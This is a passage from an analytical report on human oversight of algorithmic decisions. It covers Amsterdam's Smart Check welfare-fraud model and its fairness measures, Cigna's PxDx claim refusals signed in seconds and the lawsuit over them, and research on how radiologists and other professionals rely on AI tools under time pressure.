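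These curves can take any shape, unlike the straight lines of a linear model. The training program builds them from many small decision trees. It takes the features in turn, and each tree uses a single feature to correct a little of the remaining error. The trees for each feature therefore add up to one curve, which a person can plot and read.

The city gave the model 15 features, including previous benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It flagged applicants who scored above 0.56. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting value is −0.30. An applicant gets +0.25 for having received benefits before, +0.35 for four addresses, −0.10 for her assets, +0.20 for her income, +0.10 for the combination of assets and income, and −0.05 for everything else. The total is 0.45, which converts to a probability score of 0.61, so the model flags her. If she had only one address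 and got +0.05 for it instead, her total would be 0.15 and her score 0.54, just under the threshold.

An employee could sort these contributions and see that the addresses mattered most. Other methods estimate similar lists for complex models, but this list is faithful because it is the model's own calculation. In the developers' tests on five datasets, the explainable boosting machine was about as accurate as leading methods that are harder to interpret.

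However, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* that each curve is a single estimate whose uncertainty normally takes a lot of computing to measure, which makes it hard to know which features matter. Smart Check learned from about 3,400 past investigations, and another 3,400 might have produced different curves. The curves also can't show which groups of people are more likely to have, for example, four addresses. The city had left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes, but other features could still be associated with nationality. Checking this required data on the applicants' nationality, which was not in the model.

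### What the city disclosed, and to whom

The city described the model in the government's Algorithm Register, under the title *Researchworthiness*. The entry sets out the model's purpose, the kinds of data it used, the impact assessments and the steps after an application was flagged. One enforcement employee was to check whether the application needed investigating, a second would investigate it, and someone from another department would decide on the benefit. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged. The city wrote instructions and trained staff to guard against automation bias, so on paper they had more support than the Polish counsellors. The entry does not specify how much time staff would have for the checks, or mention showing applicants how their scores were calculated.

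The entry also shows how disclosures can become outdated. The city last changed it in September 2025 and marks the algorithm as out of use. But the entry still contains two claims written before the pilot: that the model treats most groups more equally than the existing process, and that it picks out applications better than staff do. It doesn't tell readers that the pilot contradicted both.

Several advisers approved the project, including the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. The city also had its own step-by-step method for finding and reducing bias, which *The Fairness Handbook* (Muhammad, 2022) set out for its staff.

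In autumn 2021, city employees first presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and others. The council's comments led them to reduce the number of variables and drop age, but in March 2022 it asked the city to stop the experiment. It argued that the project affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead. In openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen participation methods for Artificial Intelligence*, the city later credited the Participation Council with "valuable input" but did not mention its request to stop. Recipients could influence the model's design, but not the decision to use one. The elected city council had even less say. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, recalled that councillors heard about Smart Check only in March 2023, the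 month officials planned to start the pilot.

Journalists got further than the councillors. In January 2023 Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, requested documents, code and data. Its report *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes the journalists' surprise when the city immediately handed over what they had asked for, after months or years of resistance from agencies elsewhere. European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists wrote tests, city employees ran them on the real data, and the journalists received totals for each group. The journalists had to trust the city's numbers, but they saw no sign that anyone had altered them. The city also could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Such access is rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that there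 are still comparatively few independent evaluations of systems in use at public bodies.

### Two measures that point in opposite directions

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 percent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

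"More often" refers to the measure the city had chosen, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. Officials chose it to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It is also practical, because calculating it requires checking only the applications the model flagged.

The original model flagged 34.58 percent of Dutch applicants and 53.04 percent of non-Dutch applicants. It wrongly flagged 13.70 percent of all Dutch applicants and 17.68 percent of all non-Dutch applicants, so non-Dutch applicants were worse off by the city's measure. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong, 39.6 percent compared with 33.3 percent for non-Dutch applicants. Someone who wants a flag to be equally likely to be right for both groups would therefore conclude that the model was biased against Dutch applicants.

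A third measure, the false-positive rate, covers only people who did not deserve investigation. The model flagged 25.86 percent of them among Dutch applicants and 43.88 percent among non-Dutch applicants. Together, the published figures imply that 47 percent of the Dutch and 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data counted as worth investigating. This difference in base rates is the source of the conflict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains it with an identity that Chouldechova, a co-author of two of the Allegheny studies, published in 2017. In symbols, it is:

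FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false-positive rate, p the base rate, PPV the share of flags that are correct, and FNR the share of cases deserving investigation that the model misses. The formula gives a false-positive rate of 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Dutch applicants and 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59 = 0.44 for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had made flags equally reliable in both groups and missed the same share of deserving cases in each, only the first factor would differ. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants would still be about 1.7 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be flagged.

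The conflict disappears only if base rates are equal or predictions are perfect. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for risk scores, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends this work to any finite checklist of fairness criteria. The theorems show that a model can't meet all the criteria at once, but a more accurate model could still narrow several gaps in error rates together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it claims that reducing bias by one measure always increases it by another.

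The best measure depends on what a wrong decision does to people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal miss rates may matter most for a test that only triggers a second look, and equal false-positive rates for a decision to detain someone. Smart Check triggered only a second look, but that could include a home visit, so the city had good reason to focus on wrong flags. Its decision to measure them as a share of everyone in each group, rather than of those who had done nothing wrong, is harder to defend. With these base rates, if the model had wrongly flagged exactly 14 percent of each group, the city would have called the result equal, even though the model would have flagged 26 percent of the Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong and 35 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong.

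### Reweighting and the pilot

To correct the bias, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that investigators had judged worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases it did the reverse. This weakened the association between nationality and suspicion in the data. Nationality was not one of the model's 15 features, so the reweighting could affect the model only by changing the curves for those features.

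After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal tests it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong had grown substantially. A gap between full-time parents and people without children, which the city had not examined, had also grown substantially. Changing the curves to help one group may have raised the scores of another.

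The pilot took place in mid-2023, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the model flagged more people than before, and a flagged application was barely more likely to warrant investigation. The comparison with caseworkers is rough because the sources disagree about their role in the pilot. Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced their screening, while according to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application alongside the model.

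The model probably flagged too many applicants because more than half of its training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of the beneficiary population. If half the training cases but only 7 percent of real applicants deserved investigation, and the two groups were otherwise alike, an applicant who scored 0.56 would have about a 9 percent chance of deserving investigation. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

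The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Chance may have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men, it would have wrongly flagged about 26 more women than men, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance in roughly one pilot in 13. But the city had promised a model without bias, and Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He and others wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with enormous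 bias.

### What remained in dispute

Openness helped outsiders confirm the city's findings and discover the problem with parents, which the city's own tests had missed. It also meant Groot Wassink had to defend the results in public, which may have made it easier to stop the project. The readable curves contributed less, because the city and the journalists found the bias by comparing outcomes across groups, a test that works equally well on a black-box model.

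Neither the curves nor the tests could show whether the labels were right. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, which the city says it consulted, warned that a model trained on past investigations would reproduce historic biases. Wrong labels would also distort the fairness figures. If investigators judged the same error more severely in a non-Dutch applicant's file, some flags counted as correct were wrong, and the figure of 33.3 percent is too low. The difference in base rates would then partly reflect the investigators' judgement. To find out, the city would have needed other people to judge the same files without knowing the applicants' nationality.

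The choice of measure was also more than a statistical matter. TU Eindhoven's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), a report on algorithms and discrimination, notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far quantitative methods overlap with the legal test for discrimination. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts argues that numbers alone cannot show whether a distinction is justified. She adds that a model can be made to select equal numbers of men and women in countless ways, many of which may have nothing to do with the reason for wanting equality. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, raised a related objection to the reweighting, that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighbourhoods,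 and the city would have trouble noticing.

De Zwart objected mainly to the project itself. He doubts that a government can legitimately use data on past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, and would rather see an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council had also distrusted the plan from the start. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker thought the money might have been better spent on staff who talk to residents in person.

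The council's argument that so few applications are fraudulent also applies to caseworkers, who screen every application too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, considers returning to their judgement a decision as well, because the city's own analysis had found the caseworkers' process biased against women and Dutch nationals. Van der Vliet agrees that the process discriminates and says her group has always said so, but she never saw this as a reason to add an algorithm. Bodaar has ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

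## Cigna's claim reviews: how much time a decision was given

For more than a decade Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, has used a program called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to check bills for certain tests and treatments. The program only compares codes, so it is easy to understand. When the codes on a bill don't match, a doctor employed by Cigna signs the refusal to pay. These doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal, according to internal records seen by journalists. Policyholders have sued the company, arguing that a signature given that quickly is not a doctor's decision.

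### How a claim reaches a doctor

After treating a patient, a doctor sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. According to Cigna, the program checks whether the company considers the procedure medically necessary for that diagnosis. For vitamin D tests, there are more than 200 such diagnoses. If the codes match, the program approves payment automatically; otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who reviews claims for the insurer.

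Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had one of these claims. In the autumn of 2021 his doctor suspected that a vitamin D deficiency was causing his bone pain, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though documenting one would normally have required a test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. ProPublica, an American news outlet, reported his case in March 2023 as part of an investigation with The Capitol Forum.

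Cigna could have explained the program's part to van Terheyden in one line, by saying that the diagnosis code on the bill was not on the list for that test. That would have been faithful, and even useful, since a doctor can resubmit a bill with a corrected code. But van Terheyden objected that his symptoms justified the test, and only someone who had read his file could respond to that. The medical director named on the first letter was formally answerable for the refusal. If she signed it without opening the file, as former employees describe the process, she had no medical reasons of her own to give him.

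### The internal records and Cigna's reply

ProPublica relied on interviews with former employees and on company documents, including a spreadsheet that listed the medical directors and the number of PxDx cases each had handled. Former Cigna doctors said these numbers were refusals. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's medical directors refused more than 300,000 claims. Cheryl Dopke, who signed van Terheyden's letter, refused roughly 60,000 in a single month and 121,000 in the first two months of the year. One colleague refused more than 80,000 in two months, and another refused more than 63,000. If all these figures cover the same period and the total was close to 300,000, three people signed almost nine in ten of the refusals.

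The average of 1.2 seconds also comes from the company's records. Doctors signed claims in batches, so the average does not mean that a doctor looked at each claim for 1.2 seconds. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 claims, or a fifth of a second each. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed the system, told ProPublica that neither doctors nor nurses reviewed these claims. He also defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

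Cigna (2023) responded in a press release that the reporting had misrepresented the process. According to the company, PxDx checks bills after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from getting care. It covers about 50 low-cost procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, and refusals make up less than 1 percent of the claims Cigna receives. Most patients pay nothing extra, because doctors in Cigna's network should not bill them for a refused claim. Cigna adds in a longer account that the program pays 94 percent of the claims it checks automatically, and that medical directors have no incentive to refuse the rest.

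Most of this is compatible with ProPublica's report, which had already said that the refusals concerned payment and that Cigna did not use PxDx for all claims. The numbers are also compatible, since 300,000 refusals would be the remaining 6 percent if the program checked about 5 million claims in those two months.

The main disagreement is about what the doctors did. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another. It said medical directors could approve a refusal after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information". Two former Cigna doctors had told ProPublica that the claims reached them without even the patient's race and gender.

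Cigna also insists that PxDx is neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. PxDx isn't artificial intelligence in the current sense of the term, but a fixed procedure for matching codes is an algorithm by any ordinary definition. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The label matters little to the dispute, because the policyholders object that doctors left this decision to a program, and their objection doesn't depend on how complex the program was.

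### What the law requires and what the court has decided

The policyholders sued in a federal court in California in July 2023. Their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, but that its doctors signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files. The complaint takes the 1.2-second figure from ProPublica, so it does not corroborate it. It also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, a number from a study of plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces. However, ProPublica found a Cigna document estimating that 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

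Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge mostly assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether the conduct they describe would break the law. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California issued an *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, which let part of the case continue.

His first reason concerned the wording of the insurance plans. ERISA, a federal law on employee benefits, requires a company that administers an employer's health plan to follow the plan's terms. Cigna argued that it had done so because its medical directors were the ones using PxDx. Drozd rejected this, reasoning that if the plan requires a medical director to decide, Cigna can't let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

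The second reason was a California statute that allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, to refuse a request as medically unnecessary. Drozd wrote that, on the facts alleged, the program made the refusals, and doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each could not even provide oversight. Cigna objected that ERISA overrides state law on this point. But ERISA exempts state laws that regulate insurance, and Drozd held that this statute is one of them. The statute prevents Californians from buying a cheaper policy under which someone or something other than a licensed professional decides.

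Cigna won on other points. Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. Cigna had submitted evidence of this, and the three plaintiffs had offered none against it. Whether PxDx handled their claims is one of the few factual questions the court has settled. It has not found that the doctors spent 1.2 seconds per claim or that Cigna broke the law.

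Those questions will take at least another year to resolve. Two plaintiffs were left by August 2026, when the parties filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. Under the proposed timetable, both sides would have until March 2027 to argue whether the plaintiffs may represent other policyholders as a class. The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

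Other rules require someone to examine the individual case. California's insurance regulations call for a "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of a claim. Maryland requires the doctors who evaluate claims under employers' group plans to be objective and flexible, and its insurance regulator told ProPublica that a medical director who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply. Since January 2025, a California law, SB 1120, has prohibited insurers from letting AI, an algorithm or any other software tool refuse care as medically unnecessary. That wording would cover an insurer's program even if it was not an algorithm. The law also requires the doctor who makes the decision to consider the patient's own clinical history and circumstances.

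These rules specify who must decide and what that person must consider, but set no minimum time. A court has to infer whether a real review took place, and the time spent is some of the best evidence available.

### What fits into 100 hours

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. At five minutes each, about the time a Polish counsellor had for an interview, they would take 25,000 hours. A doctor who works eight hours a day works roughly 320 hours in two months, so the 1.2-second reviews would take less than a third of one doctor's time over that period, while five-minute reviews would need about 78 doctors working full time.

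If Dopke had spent every working hour of those two months on her 121,000 refusals, she would have had nine and a half seconds for each, which is too little to open a file and read it. So if the counts in the spreadsheet are correct, she could not have reviewed each case individually, even if Cigna is right that the average of 1.2 seconds is inaccurate.

The same calculation applies to any kind of decision support. If staff have T hours for N cases and a proper check takes t hours, the share of cases they can check is at most

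T / (N × t)

In 100 hours, at five minutes per check, the doctors could check at most 1,200 of the 300,000 claims, or 0.4 percent. A good explanation can raise that limit by making each check faster. If it cut the time to one minute, they could check 6,000 claims, or 2 percent, and would still sign the other 294,000 unchecked. At four words a second, a doctor would take ten seconds to read a 40-word explanation, but the average of 1.2 seconds per claim is enough for only about five words. In this case she would also have learned little from the explanation, because she already knew that the codes didn't match. To find out whether the refusal was right, she needed the patient's record.

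Even a small amount of time can be useful if an organisation uses it well. Cigna's doctors could have used their 100 hours to examine a random sample of 1,200 refusals thoroughly. They could then have estimated the share of wrong refusals to within about three percentage points, and the company could have corrected its lists of diagnoses. This would have tested the rule far better than signing 300,000 refusals. But it would not have given each patient the individual review that the plans and the California statute require, and someone like van Terheyden, whose case the list did not fit, would still have received a refusal unless his case was in the sample.

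Cigna allowed so little time for each decision because longer reviews would have defeated the purpose of the program. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary refusal, which involves a nurse and a medical director, can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so it had made more sense for Cigna to pay for cheap procedures. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list, which it went on to do. It estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. Reviewing those claims individually, at even $200 each, would have cost about $3.6 million, more than the refusals saved.

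Muney argued that everyone gains when insurers avoid unnecessary care at low cost, and that reviewing each refusal by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors. Cigna had not examined these claims individually before either, since it had paid for the nerve test "for all conditions without review". But under that earlier practice the insurer or the employer bore the cost of an unnecessary test, whereas refusing claims without review could leave the doctor or the patient with the bill for a necessary one.

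Other organisations also introduce a tool to save time and then count on staff to supervise it. *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, a review of the use of AI in health care, describes how expecting professionals to work faster can leave them too little time to check the results. In one of its examples, from the courts, judges were supposed to study a case file, reach their own conclusion and compare it with the computer's, but when short of time they often followed the recommendation without reading the file separately.

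### When haste makes people rely on bad advice

Cigna's doctors are an extreme case, because someone who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds is not weighing advice. Most people who use decision support have some time to think, though often less than they would like. Many researchers assume that such people rely more on a machine when they are in a hurry. *Offloading Score* (2026) uses this assumption to validate a new measure of reliance. In the study, 20 people had one hour to build a web application with any AI tools they liked, and another 20 had four hours. A valid measure was expected to give the first group higher scores. Because the study assumes that haste increases reliance, it is not an independent test of that claim. Experiments that do test it have produced more complicated results.

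In one of the most relevant studies, *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked without AI, then judged the same images again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate. Both times, they judged half of the images under a time limit.

The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and offset some of the harm done by the time limit. But wrong advice also led experts who had been right the first time to switch to a wrong answer, at a rate of about 7 percent. The time limit did not make these switches more frequent, but it made the errors larger because the experts moved further towards the AI's figure.

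Even under the time limit, the experts' own first estimates influenced their final answers slightly more than the AI's did. Experienced experts relied on the AI less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. The study had only 28 participants and one task, so it can't show how much stronger the effect would be under the pressure of a full working day.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports a similar split. Participants judged whether faces matched, with help from a simulated facial recognition system, and followed the system most when they had the least time. This mostly benefited them, because the system was more accurate than they were, and its help improved their results most under the greatest time pressure. Even with help, though, they never did as well as the system alone. They did not accept its errors significantly more often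 when rushed, but the system made so few errors that the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

Relying more on a system therefore doesn't always mean relying on it too much. If a tool is usually right and a hurried person often isn't, following the tool is sensible, though it harms the minority of people about whom the tool is wrong. Haste also may not always increase reliance. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study that found more reliance under time limits and another that found less, and suggest that the effect depends on the task.

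More time does not guarantee better judgement either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake deliberated longer over an AI's recommendations, yet tended to defer more often to the wrong ones. This difference was a trend, not a firm result, but it counts against the idea that people who take longer must be checking more carefully. They may spend the extra time persuading themselves that the AI is right.

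The timing of a delay also matters. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) compared two kinds of ten-second delay. When participants' trust in the AI was low, some saw a message that the AI was "thinking" before its recommendation appeared. This did not improve their decisions. When trust was high, others had to wait between seeing the recommendation and giving their final answer, which gave them time to question the advice. They made fewer mistakes about whether to follow the AI, and their final decisions were more accurate.

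Adding ten seconds to each decision is an easy remedy in a laboratory, but for 300,000 refusals it would have added 833 hours to the 100 that Cigna's doctors spent.

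## Radiologists in one hospital: the work it takes to question an opaque tool

Unlike Cigna's doctors, who signed refusals without opening a file, radiologists at a large American teaching hospital looked at the patient's images and formed their own opinion before they saw what an AI tool had found. They worked in three departments, each with a tool that gave no reasons for its results. Only the radiologists who looked for lung cancer regularly changed their conclusions because of the tool. Those who diagnosed breast cancer or assessed children's bone age mostly ignored theirs. Opacity alone therefore does not determine whether professionals can use such a tool.

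*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports a study of 40 radiologists at a hospital it calls Urbanside. Starting in January 2019, the researchers spent more than 500 hours over ten months observing the radiologists at work, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and held 33 interviews. The radiologists also taught students and junior doctors and often reasoned aloud, so the researchers could record doubts that no computer log would contain. All three tools used neural networks and had done well in published tests. US rules did not allow the tools to continue learning after approval, so the findings concern fixed software from 2019.

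### Three tools that gave no reasons

A CT scan shows the chest as a stack of thin slices. Hundreds of small white circles may be visible, most of them normal tissue or bone, and the radiologist has to find the few that are nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. At Urbanside, radiologists searched the scan themselves first, then clicked an icon to jump to the first spot the tool had circled. The tool's results differed from theirs in most cases, usually because it had circled areas they had not considered nodules. They regularly revised their diagnosis after checking these marks. One radiologist found three unexpected circles, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. When the tool was out of order, another put the scan aside, messaged and then phoned the technician, and reluctantly wrote her report without it.

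In the breast department, each radiologist saw over 100 patients a day and spent an average of less than three minutes on each. They also read the images first and then clicked to display the tool's marks: a star for a suspected mass, a triangle for calcifications (flecks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer) and a plus sign for both. Again the tool's results differed from theirs in the large majority of cases, mostly because the tool had marked more. The radiologists glanced at the extra marks and dismissed them, often because they had already seen the spot and judged it harmless. They also didn't rely on the absence of a mark. One explained that you could not cancel the biopsy of a worrying area just because the tool had left it unmarked.

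Radiologists assess bone age by comparing an X-ray of a child's hand with a book of standard images, one for each year of age. The result helps doctors decide whether to treat the child with growth hormone. The tool entered its estimate in the draft report before the radiologist opened the case, but she formed her own view before consulting it. The two estimates roughly agreed in about a third of cases. The tool produced ages such as 11 years 8 months, while radiologists reported whole years and could not see how anyone would arrive at the months. In one case, a radiologist estimated a boy's bone age at between 8 and 9, and the tool estimated close to 10. She checked the X-ray against the book again, found nothing new, and kept her estimate.

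These disagreements over bone age may have mattered less than their number suggests. Radiologists also report whether a child's bone age is normal for the child's real age, and in published tests the tool agreed with them on this in over 95 percent of cases. An estimate in months can differ from an estimate in years without changing that answer. Radiologists also differ substantially from one another when they use the most common manual method, according to *Beyond chronological age*, a study of a commercial bone-age tool.

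### How the lung radiologists checked a mark

Lebovitz and colleagues use the term "AI interrogation practices" for the ways experts relate a tool's output to their own knowledge. The term suggests that the lung radiologists questioned the tool, but they had no way to do so. Instead, they examined the patient's scan again.

The radiologists first zoomed in on the circled area and scrolled through the neighbouring slices to distinguish a nodule, which ends abruptly, from a blood vessel, which continues from one slice to the next. They then changed the contrast to judge the spot's size, shape and density. If the patient had earlier scans, they looked for the same spot there, because one that is still three millimetres after five years is probably harmless. Finally, they accepted the mark, rejected it, or combined it with their own finding in a new conclusion.

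These steps gave the radiologist his own reason for the final diagnosis, though they did not reveal how the tool had arrived at its result. One radiologist looked at two unexpected marks and recognised parts of bones that protrude into the chest and can resemble nodules. He could take responsibility for the diagnosis without being able to explain the tool, because he could tell the patient's doctor exactly what was there.

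This checking took extra time, although the researchers did not measure how much. Radiologists normally ask a colleague for a second opinion only when they are in serious doubt, but the tools gave one for every patient, so even simple cases took longer. The lung radiologists were under heavy pressure too, but they made the time because they believed the tool caught nodules they would miss. In the breast department, one extra minute per patient would have added 100 minutes to the working day. Lebovitz and colleagues note that vendors nevertheless tend to advertise such tools as time-savers.

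The researchers did not have the patients' long-term outcomes, so it is unknown whether the checking was worth the effort. The lung radiologists felt more certain after investigating a mark, but their conclusions may have been wrong. The breast radiologists may have been right to ignore their tool. In one case, a radiologist had called a patient back because of an area the tool had not marked, and a colleague then judged the area benign. Following the tool would have spared this patient a second visit, but one case is not enough to estimate how many cancers the tool would have missed.

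### Why only one department did it

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three factors that may explain the difference: whether the tool could reduce the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time pressure they were under, and how much other evidence their images offered. They found no differences linked to seniority or attitudes towards AI. The study covered only three departments, which differed in several ways at once, so it allows some explanations to be compared but can't establish which factor mattered most.

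Radiologists in all three Urbanside departments formed their own view before looking at the tool's result, but one department used the tool carefully and the other two neglected it. The order of reading therefore can't explain the difference. In Allegheny County, the same order may have helped child-welfare staff depart from a risk score. Forming a view first may protect people from accepting a result uncritically, but it doesn't make them take the result seriously. Lebovitz and colleagues describe the breast and bone-age radiologists as either ignoring results or accepting them blindly, but in almost all the cases they recount from these departments, the radiologists ignored the results.

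The nature of the task explains more. Lung radiologists worried most about overlooking a nodule, and a circle on the scan showed them where to look again. Breast radiologists worried more about whether an abnormality they had already found was malignant, and a star next to it didn't help them decide. The bone-age tool gave only a number, which the radiologist could check only against the X-ray she had just read.

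In the bone-age department, an explanation might have helped. Radiologists there suspected that the tool relied on the wrist bones, which one of them paid less attention to because they vary more than the fingers. A map of the areas that had most influenced the estimate could have shown whether they were right. Software to produce such maps existed for this algorithm, but Urbanside had not installed it. But the radiologists might not have used the maps. Simkute (2024) found in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* that experts often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their task.

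The lung tool may also have been the best of the three. The researchers did not count how often each tool was right at Urbanside, and good results in published tests don't guarantee good results in a particular hospital. Breast radiologists complained that their tool marked scars and harmless calcifications. If most of its marks were false, the radiologists had good reason not to spend their three minutes on them. A lung radiologist said that her tool occasionally found something real that she had seen and disregarded, so she kept going back to it. Her habit of checking may therefore have been a result of the tool's quality rather than the reason it was useful.

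A randomised trial at six American radiology departments in 2018 and 2019 suggests that assessing bone age can be a suitable task for such a tool. According to Radiology Business' *AI improves radiologists’ skeletal-age assessment accuracy while reducing interpretation times*, the 93 radiologists' estimates were off by 5.4 months with an algorithm's help and by 6 months without it. This gain in accuracy is small, about 18 days, and appeared at five of the six sites. The median reading time fell from 142 to 102 seconds.

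The time saved suggests that these radiologists worked differently from those at Urbanside. The trial's registration, Stanford's *Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-based Algorithm for Skeletal Age Assessment*, states that they would see the algorithm's output and incorporate it into their normal workflow. A radiologist who makes her own estimate and then compares it with the algorithm's is unlikely to finish sooner than one who only makes her own. Many of them therefore probably started from the algorithm's number, which was faster but left them without an independent estimate to compare it with.

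### Five years of alerts for pulmonary embolism

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers enough years to show how radiologists' use of a tool changes over time, which ten months of observation can't do. It analyses 117,063 scans, taken between 2012 and 2024, of patients with a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. More than 30 percent of people with an untreated embolism die, compared with fewer than 10 percent of those treated. The reports were signed by 389 radiologists. Their hospital system introduced an AI tool at eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022, and 53,880 of the scans have a recorded AI result.

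This tool gave radiologists more information than the tools at Urbanside did. When it detected an embolism, it displayed an orange alert and a heat map over the suspicious region of the image. It also moved the scan to the top of the queue, but radiologists had nearly always opened the scan before the alert arrived. So in practice the tool served as a second reader and did little to determine which scans were read first.

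Radiologists agreed with the tool 84 percent of the time when it reported an embolism and 97 percent of the time when it reported none. This gap arises largely because embolisms are rare, although Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily. In 1,000 scans, the tool flagged about 107, and radiologists rejected 17 of these flags. They also diagnosed an embolism in 16 of the 893 scans it had not flagged. The two kinds of disagreement were about equally common, but 17 is a much larger share of 107 than 16 is of 893.

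The study also reports that the number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled after the tool's introduction, from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, while time to diagnosis and mortality stayed roughly the same. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the tool made the work more efficient without harming patients, but their data support this only weakly. The monthly figures count only scans for suspected embolism, which even at 10.4 a month are a small part of a radiologist's work. The number of radiologists who signed these reports fell from 309 before the tool to 187 afterwards, so the hospitals may have concentrated the scans among fewer people. The time to diagnosis, about 3.6 hours, starts when a doctor orders the scan and includes the wait for the scanner, so it can't show whether radiologists read faster or slower.

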